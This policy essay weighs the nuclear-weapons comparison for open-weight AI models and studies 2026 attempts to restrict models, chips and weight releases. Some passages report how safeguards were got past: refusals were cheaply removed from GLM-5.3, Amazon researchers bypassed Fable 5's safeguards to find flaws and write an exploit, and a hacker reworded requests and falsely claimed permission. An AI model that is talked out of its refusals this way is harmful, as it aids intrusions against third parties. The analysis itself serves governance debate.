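Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said at a Toronto conference in February 2024 that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). He thought it was too late to slow AI down, so he wanted regulators to keep large models closed. That August, he explained that training a large model can cost over $100 million, which most criminal groups can't afford, but those who download the weights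 only have to pay for fine-tuning (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*).

Hinton is right about the cost, as Anthropic showed when it cheaply removed GLM-5.3's refusals. But his comparison holds only if a downloaded model is also about as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, and the "terrible cyber attacks" he warned of are much less dangerous than that.

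The investor Vinod Khosla worried instead about losing an economic and technological contest with China, according to Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. On 2 March 2024 he asked a fellow investor, Marc Andreessen, whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, and Andreessen's invests in AI start-ups.

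Andreessen called the nuclear comparison absurd, partly because "AI isn't nukes, it's math", but he first considered what it would mean if taken literally. An AI laboratory like the Manhattan Project, he wrote, would need security vetting, constant surveillance of its staff and armed guards. He thought the real laboratories were so badly protected that China was probably copying all their work every night.

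The slogan is an incomplete argument. Much of a bomb's design is also mathematics, and three young physicists designed one from public sources in the 1960s. Muth (2025), in *Open-Source Nukes*, argues that scarce and closely guarded fissile material does more than secrecy to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. If so, Andreessen has found a real difference, because mathematics involves no scarce material to guard. But the lack of such material makes a dangerous model harder to control and does not reduce the danger.

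Dario Amodei applies the comparison to hardware. In January 2026, as the American government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). His reason, given in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and he expects those years to determine who first builds AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. He is afraid of a government with huge data centres, so he can consistently make this comparison and still oppose a ban on open weights. But the comparison is exaggerated, because a chip is a tool for making a model and is therefore more like a centrifuge than a bomb.

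The most detailed version comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want great powers to deter one another, and to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. The second aim has three parts:

- Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is and stopping smugglers, as governments do with enriched uranium.
- Information security means protecting weights and research ideas from thieves and from employees who want to leak them.
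- AI security means filters, identity checks and government tests for the models that companies offer to the public.

Publishing a model's weights defeats both information security and AI security, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists, but not on open weights in general. They think public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. Preventing theft by the best state spies would mean dismissing many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on.

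### Nine points of comparison

| | Nuclear weapons | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium or plutonium, for every weapon | Chips: thousands to train a frontier model, one server to run GLM-5.3 |
| Copying | Each new weapon needs more material | Each new copy needs only a download |
| Detection | Large plants and radioactive material | Large data centres for training, but only a file afterwards |
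| Holders | Nine states | Anyone who can rent a server |
| Civilian use | Mostly power stations, which need only low enrichment | Most use is civilian, and attackers use the same file |
| Harm | Enormous and beyond doubt | Real in hacking, uncertain in biology |
| Attribution and deterrence | States expect retaliation | Attackers are often anonymous |
| Defence | Very little | Quick for some software, slow for disease |
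| Recall | Governments can dismantle weapons | Nobody can recall the copies |

Copying is the clearest difference. GLM-5.3's weights take up 744 gigabytes at 8 bits each. On a line that carries 1 gigabit per second, sending them takes

744 × 8 / 1 = 5,952 seconds

or about 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the sender still has the original. If everyone who had the file passed it to one new person in each such period, a single copy would become 1,024 in under 17 hours. A state that gives away 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has 25 kilograms less, and has to run its centrifuges again to replace it.

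A model is also much easier to hide than the process of making it. The proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of a 960-megawatt data-centre campus powered by a nuclear plant, and argues that outsiders can detect and monitor both. But the finished model fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

Deterrence works on governments because they have cities and armies to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it works much less well on terrorists, so they want to limit what terrorists can do. Computer espionage falls between these two cases. The groups that used ARTEX apparently belonged to states, but investigators could not always prove it, and governments don't threaten war over stolen documents.

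Because models cannot be recalled, inspectors also could not verify disarmament. South Africa could show inspectors its dismantled weapons programme and its remaining uranium, but a company or government that deleted a model could never prove that it had kept no copy.

Only some of these differences weaken the proliferation argument. An open model is less alarming than a bomb because its harm is smaller or less certain, defenders can sometimes repair the weakness it exploits, and nearly all its users are harmless. But it is also easier to copy and hide, and it cannot be taken back. A critic who cites all of these differences to reject the nuclear comparison has shown that controls on uranium would not work on weights, but the failure of those controls is not a reason to worry less about weights.

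### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Nuclear technology and AI are most alike in how they are made. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) compares the two processes in an appendix. Miners extract uranium ore, which plants refine and then enrich to a low or high level. Similarly, factories make chips, which developers use to train a model to a low or high level of capability. Every stage of both processes is slow and expensive, and governments could monitor it.

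Sastry and colleagues point out that the parallel between chips and uranium is inexact, because uranium is the material an enrichment plant processes, whereas chips process data. They therefore compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The difference matters for control because chips, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can be reused to train another model.

In some ways chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists products that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips. The controls could also apply to only a small share of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 the best AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips and only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

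Unlike uranium, a chip can also help to enforce the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could prove their location by answering signals from several known places. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a message from Singapore within two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore. A chip that fails the test could switch itself off. This would make smuggled chips less useful, but a chip in a permitted country would still run GLM-5.3 for whoever rented it.

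Chips, however, are not radioactive, so inspectors couldn't find them with detectors at ports or trace them by their emissions, which is one of the best tools inspectors have for uranium and plutonium.

The main limit of the nuclear comparison is that model weights can be published, and Sastry and colleagues find nothing like this in the nuclear case. A leaked bomb design does little damage to non-proliferation because whoever obtains it still has to get the material. Downloading a model is more like downloading the enriched uranium itself, since the user doesn't need the thousands of chips that trained it.

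Sastry and colleagues urged governments in February 2024 to act before such weights were widely available. It is too late to do that for hacking at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, since GLM-5.3 is already public, but governments can still do it for more capable models.

### The critics and Hatz's reply

Much of the expert debate is about institutions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a similar agency for AI.

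Several nuclear specialists objected to using the IAEA as a model for regulating AI. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) accepted that the model looked reasonable at first sight but thought it fit AI poorly. Digital Watch's summary lists three of his reasons: nobody has established how AI would destroy the world, private companies dominate the field, and AI is intangible, so inspectors can't guard it as they guard uranium. Afina and Lewis (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Backovsky and Bryson, in an article for the think tank CIRSD, also name Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda as objectors.

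Kaushik's main objection, which Klyman and Piliero (2024) share in *AI and the A-bomb*, is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear weapon has one use, while the same language model may write software, teach a child and help a burglar. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Such rules make sense for a hospital or a bank, but they do little about an attacker with a downloaded model, who doesn't work in a regulated sector.

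Hatz (2025) answers the critics in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. She sorts them into four problem areas, and one study from each gives an idea of the range:

- **Early development.** Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals behind.
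- **International security.** Stafford and co-authors model a race in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Mauricio Baker finds that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in time.
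- **Domestic safety rules.** Wasil and co-authors borrow a principle from nuclear power, that an operator must show that certain risks are below a set limit.

Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list, but she finds three uses for the comparison that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely similar. One is to supply concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. Working out the parallel also shows how the two differ, since nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

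Boudreaux and co-authors conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that seems to lock in one country's lead. The differences between nuclear weapons and AI can also make the comparison more informative, because it is useful to know which nuclear policies would clearly fail for AI.

Third, the comparison can widen the range of policies people will discuss. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed international ownership of nuclear plants, and that precedent makes it harder to dismiss international control of the largest data centres as unthinkable.

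This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is worthless, but it doesn't support Hinton's remark about Radio Shack, which depends on the danger being similar. The 43 works also don't show how widely the comparison is accepted, because Hatz's selection favours people who had already found nuclear history useful. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. She also acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check what would have happened under different policies.

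### Is the danger comparable?

For any weapon, a rough estimate of the yearly harm is

expected harm = holders × share who attack × chance of success × damage per success

Few states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945, but a nuclear attack would do immense damage. Far more people have open models. Suppose a million people can run a dangerous model, one in 100,000 of them tries to cause mass harm in a given year, and 1% of those attempts succeed. That is ten attempts a year and one success every ten years on average. If a success kills 100 people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If it starts a pandemic that kills ten million, the expected toll is a million deaths a year.

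These numbers are all invented, but the two results differ by a factor of 100,000 only because the damage differs by that much. A comparison with nuclear weapons therefore has to rest on pathogens, or on some future ability that could do comparable damage. Attacks like those recorded so far would not justify it, however many people could carry them out.

The evidence on pathogens is inconclusive. The 2025 laboratory trial could rule out only a large benefit to novices, and the models it tested are now old. Stewart's complaint that nobody has established a path to catastrophe still has force, though a biological path is easier to describe than most. With nuclear weapons, governments knew from Hiroshima what a bomb does to a city. Hatz reports that, according to several of the studies she reviewed, agreement on AI is harder partly because no event has united opinion as Hiroshima did.

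Given this uncertainty, someone who calls an open model "like a nuclear weapon" is predicting how dangerous it will be, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons is a known fact. The uncertainty does not prove that open models are safe.

### Is control feasible?

Controlling AI models is more realistic before release than after. Nuclear rules have to cover about 190 countries, while perhaps a dozen companies can train a model near the frontier, and their data centres are hard to hide. But one company that refuses to cooperate is enough to undo the others' restraint.

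Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", partly modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. It would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. One ceiling they mention is 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per active weight per token, a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active weights, would reach the ceiling after

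10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

That is a realistic amount of text for a large model, so the rule could catch the training of the strongest open ones.

The ceiling would not stop what attackers do afterwards. Anthropic needed 2,200 hours of chip time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which is about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly one three-thousandth of the ceiling. A ceiling low enough to prevent this would also forbid much ordinary research.

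Any fixed ceiling also becomes less effective over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years developers could do with 3 × 10²³ operations what now takes 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that experts keep revising the limit. Sastry and colleagues conclude more modestly that controls on chips may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does.

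Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident about chips. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But even when the correlation is strong across models of very different sizes, similar models, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, can still differ greatly. Hendrycks and colleagues also see non-proliferation as a temporary way to give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure more resilient.

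A delay can be worth having, as it was with nuclear weapons, but its value depends on what governments do with the time. Nuclear controls have lasted for decades because every new weapon needs new fissile material. With AI, a delay ends for everyone as soon as somebody publishes an equivalent model.

### Would a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, which they wanted. Most of them did not want the weapons anyway. With AI, the same model file may contain both the useful and the dangerous capabilities. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment, but no measurement can tell a model that finds software flaws for defenders from one that finds them for attackers. The gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in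 building attacks suggests that developers have some control over how useful a model is to attackers, at least until someone trains it further.

A fair bargain would have to offer countries something for giving up the right to publish or download the strongest weights. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, would have members regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny chips to countries that stay out. The obvious offer is cheap and reliable access to closed models, but the US order of June 2026 gave other governments good reason to doubt that access would be reliable.

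China's role is the hardest question. In Amodei's comparison, China is North Korea, the dangerous buyer whom suppliers must refuse. In Hendrycks and colleagues' version, it is closer to the Soviet Union, a rival that wants to keep the weapon from terrorists as much as the United States does. They hope that if America starts to guard its chips like fissile material, China may do the same. The two approaches can conflict, because China would be joining an agreement with a country that was trying to stop it from catching up. The Soviet Union, by contrast, already had the bomb when it agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed it to keep its weapons.

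Boudreaux and co-authors argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

A narrow ban on publishing the weights of models with expert skill in virology has a better chance. China and the United States could still build such models and would only have to keep them private, which both may want to do anyway. Amodei thinks China might accept testing models for biological weapons risks for much the same reason, and Beijing has considered limiting its own companies' releases.

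Breaches would also be unusually easy to detect, because a developer who publishes weights has to let people know where to find them. But IAEA inspectors try to notice missing uranium before anyone can turn it into a bomb, whereas by the time a release was detected, anyone could already have downloaded the dangerous model. Governments would therefore have to test models before release and agree on which results were bad enough to forbid release.

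Enforcement would be at least as hard as it is in the nuclear case. A Lawfare article on proposals for an "IAEA for AI" argues that any such plan has to account for the trouble that the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart have had with Iran, Syria and Russia. Inspectors found that North Korea had lied about its plutonium, but it still built a bomb.

### Other comparisons

Nuclear weapons are one of several precedents for regulating AI. The European Union's AI Act borrows from product-safety law, and other proposals borrow from aviation and medicines. In those industries a company has to test its product before selling it, and regulators investigate accidents and order repairs. This approach suits closed models well. Testing before release also works for open-weight models, but nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, whereas an airline has to ground a faulty aircraft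 when the regulator tells it to.

As objects, model weights are much closer to encryption software than to nuclear weapons, because both are mathematics in a file. In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed the source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years without charging him, and relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

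This case is strong evidence against trying to stop a file at a border, but weaker evidence that releasing dangerous weights would turn out well. Encryption mainly protects messages and payments, and officials feared that criminals could use it to hide their conversations, whereas an AI agent can carry out the crime itself. A programmer could also write encryption software at home, while training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, so governments have a chance to act earlier.

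Published research on pathogens is the closest match for the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that biologists don't openly share instructions for making biological weapons, because a published "cookbook" could never be withdrawn. In 2011, scientists disagreed over whether to publish the full details of experiments in which two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. It reversed its position a few months later, after the scientists revised their papers, and both appeared in full in 2012. Influenza researchers meanwhile voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

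The board could delay papers because two journals controlled publication and the scientists cooperated. A developer can put weights online without asking any editor. A paper also gives every reader the same help, while a model can explain the methods to a novice who doesn't understand them.

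## Case studies of attempts to restrict models

Most attempts to restrict AI models date from 2026. They targeted access to finished models, the release of weights, or the chips that developers need for training. Each gives some evidence about whether restriction is feasible, but usually something else happening at the same time could explain the result.

### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

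Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

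Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. With this method, Fable 5 found several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

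If that is right, the order kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't already download, at least among the capabilities in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in this finding and tested only what the report contained. Officials may have worried that the same method could do more than the report showed, but their letter gave no details.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government wider access to future models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026)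 reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Restricting a closed model is clearly feasible. One letter took two models offline worldwide because Anthropic controlled the only service that offered them. A letter could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7, which is open-weight. The restriction was also very blunt. The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too, and security partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

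### Did the order cause the release of GLM-5.2?

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. Sources give different release dates because they describe different events (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

Z.ai invited people to connect the release with the order. Its founder, Jie Tang, wrote that he regretted the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" and promised "radical openness". He set the launch for 5:21, the time Anthropic had received its letter, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes the Saturday launch as unusual and suggests that Z.ai saw an easy chance for marketing.

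A model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the order cannot have caused Z.ai to build it. The order could still have led Z.ai to bring the release forward or to publish weights it would otherwise have kept. The second is unlikely, since Z.ai had published earlier models in the series. It had also launched GLM-5.1 the same way in March, first on the paid plan and later as weights, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*.

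Coincidences of this kind are also fairly common. Suppose five developers each release a notable open model every 60 days on average, at independent times. The chance that at least one release falls in the four days after any given event is

1 − (1 − 4/60)⁵ ≈ 29%

The numbers are illustrative, and the matching minute was certainly deliberate. Most likely, Z.ai had a model nearly ready and chose the day and the wording to suit the news. An internal schedule from before 12 June would show whether this is right, but none is public.

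The order did give Z.ai a good argument. Companies that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight for reasons unrelated to them, and The Context argues that reliable supply became a reason to choose open weights, alongside price. It also points out that on 13 June Z.ai offered only a hosted service, which Z.ai could switch off just as Anthropic had switched off Fable 5.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published two weeks after the order, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to work on defences instead. His main case is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these flags by rewording his requests and saying that he had permission.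 Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

The case is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that refusals do little against someone who lies about their purpose. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, because a restriction on those only has to hold until open models catch up, and defenders can use the months in between. Uren's conclusion follows if governments want to keep a capability from attackers permanently, but not if they only want to delay attackers' access to it.

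### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Two months later, Z.ai restricted one of its own models. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, Axios reported, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security. Selected security partners would work with the model in controlled environments first.

According to Noze, the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, so the delay lasted 11 days. If the number of unpatched systems halves every two months, it falls by about 12% in 11 days. If it halves every three months, it falls by about 8%. Such a short delay mainly helps defenders who already know what to fix.

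It is unclear what changed in those 11 days, because Z.ai's model card describes no safety work and the company did not publish a before-and-after test of the model's refusals. Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 refused most plainly harmful requests, but nobody outside Z.ai knows whether it had done so on 14 August. In any case, removing the refusals cost a few thousand dollars.

One visible change was the licence. Noze read it and found that it lets almost anyone do almost anything, except that a company that sells access to the model and has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must first pass a security review by Z.ai. This condition applies to large cloud companies, which can monitor their customers and ban attackers, but not to people who run the model privately. Z.ai may have added it for commercial reasons as much as for security. Licences are weak protection anyway. *Beyond the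 Binary* cites Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

The delay didn't keep the public from using GLM-5.3 either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai sold access to it throughout those 11 days, through its API and through subscriptions that started at $18 a month. An attacker could therefore use the model, but only on Z.ai's servers, where Z.ai could see his requests and close his account. Selling access before releasing the weights also makes money while demand is highest. MindStudio mentions both this and security as explanations for the delay, and they may both be true.

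Z.ai was less careful with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Flash's weights were already out while the main model's were still due. Flash later built a working chain of Chrome exploits in Anthropic's test. By Noze's count, users had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times by 2 September. Outsiders had also made compressed copies of the main model, and one set had another 75,000 downloads.

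The case shows that a company can voluntarily hold back weights even in a very competitive market, and that a short delay does little harm. It leaves open whether a company would accept a long delay. Moonshot AI had already released Kimi K3, and each extra month would have given rivals time to overtake GLM-5.3.

### Where export law reaches weights, and where it stops

The June order relied on American export law, which was written for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers what Anthropic was doing. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreign national.

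The rules do count a release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to his home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer. He never sees the weights, and the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible and so gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay disputes this because, under the department's own guidance, potential access is not a release. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

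Weights are a much better fit for export law, because anyone who holds them holds the technology. The law could plausibly require a licence before a developer sends private weights to a partner abroad or lets a foreign employee copy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The category excluded published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, so every strong open release would have shrunk the list of controlled models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Reddie describes the category as unenforced rather than abolished, but in practice nobody needs a licence under it.

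The export rules make an exception for published technology and software, so they stop applying once something is published. Under the older official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist could send a paper to a publisher abroad without a licence, since publication would make its contents public. Applied to AI, the exception has the odd result that a developer could need a licence to give weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for the whole world.

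The exception makes some sense, because requiring a licence to export a file achieves nothing once everyone has it. It also protects free speech, which would make it hard to remove. In 1999 a panel of American judges ruled that encryption source code was speech, although their court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Weights are less like speech than source code is, since no human can read them, but no court has decided whether they count as speech. A law that required permission before publishing weights would probably have to survive a free speech challenge.

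Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Candidates include chips and unpublished weights, and governments have much more experience controlling chips.

### Chips, smuggling and distillation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money, but they have not stopped Chinese developers from making the best open-weight models. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The US government banned its sale to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek already had its supply.

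If the controls were slowing open models, those models should be falling further behind closed ones as American companies build larger data centres. Interconnects reported surprise at not finding this. It counted 204 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2, which it judged the first open model to work as well as Opus 4.5 in a coding harness. That lag was no longer than the usual estimates.

That doesn't prove that the controls failed. The lag might have been even shorter without them, and there is no comparison case to test this against. American policy also changed direction several times, and by January 2026 the government was moving to allow sales of the H200 to China. The effect may also appear late. Interconnects argues that Fable 5 depended more on scale, and therefore on the best chips, than earlier Claude models did, so it may be harder to match.

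Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. The network that American prosecutors caught had moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,300 chips, more than two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to determine how much of China's progress came from smuggled chips.

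Chip controls have even less effect on a model that is already finished. According to Noze, Z.ai's instructions for GLM-5.3 covered the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day. A chip shortage may even encourage open release, because a developer that can't serve many customers itself can still win users abroad by letting foreign companies host its model.

Washington also wants to stop the distillation of American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building a platform for large-scale distillation of these models. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would gain if people believed that its Chinese rivals merely copied. Lambert also thinks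 the importance of distillation is overstated and declining.

The dates make it unlikely that Moonshot AI copied much from Fable 5. The public could use that model for about three days before the order and 15 days after it, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. The company would have had more time with older American models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved the model's improvement by having GLM-5.2 practise in a large number of simulated workspaces, many of them built by agents, with another agent grading the results. This suggests a more general limit to blocking fake accounts, because a developer that learns from graded practice has less need of a rival's answers. Blocking the accounts is therefore unlikely to keep open models far behind. It is still one of the easier restrictions to defend, because it would make copying slower and more expensive while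 placing little burden on honest users.

### The threatened ban on Chinese models

The American government came closest to acting against open models themselves in response to Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to export to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Uren thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would be added. He also cited a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

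The Commerce Department had already put Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Seventeen months later the company released the world's leading open-weight model. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down by making chips harder to get, but it did not stop the company from publishing the model or Americans from downloading it. The threats did not deter Moonshot AI either, which released the weights of Kimi K3 and later of the stronger K3.1 Pro.

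A ban on using Chinese models inside the United States would have a firmer legal basis than the June order. According to the Harvard essay, a 2019 executive order on foreign information technology was a poor fit for Fable 5 because it was designed for imports. The 2019 order fits Chinese models better for that reason, and the Commerce Department used it in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Such a ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3. It would do almost nothing to stop attackers, as Amodei argued, and would take away the kind of model that Hugging Face's investigators turned to.

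The administration does not seem to have been worried about open weights as such. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was meeting laboratories at about the same time to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones. Replacing Chinese open models with equally capable American ones may serve other purposes, but it would not help prevent proliferation.

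### China's draft controls

Beijing can stop the leading open developers before they publish, which Washington can't do. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The United States did nearly the reverse in June, when it cut off foreign users of a hosted model under rules that don't restrict published weights.

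The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not apply to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Exporters of other open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Under American rules, publication removes a technology from export control altogether, whereas the Chinese draft would apparently leave the ministry some control over future open releases. How much control will depend on whether it ever refuses a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

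The draft had no visible effect in its first weeks. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November, less than three weeks after the draft. Chinese developers have had commercial reasons to publish their weights, and a Z.ai director told ChinaTalk in 2025 that it was necessary "right now" if people abroad were to use its models. Those reasons weaken as the companies become better known. If Chinese releases stop in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the controls were the cause or the companies no longer needed to publish.

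### Proposals short of a ban

Most proposals would let developers publish weak models freely and put conditions on strong ones. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of this kind but sets no numerical limit. It admits that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Testing models before release requires a test and a pass mark, and both are hard to choose. When Z.ai allowed six hours per task on ExploitGym instead of two, GLM-5.3's completed attacks rose from 105 to 130, while Kimi K3's rose from 36 to 70. Z.ai adjusted these hours for the speed at which each model produces text, so they differ from clock time. A regulator who allowed two hours would have seen only about half of the attacks Kimi K3 completed in six, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights has no time limit.

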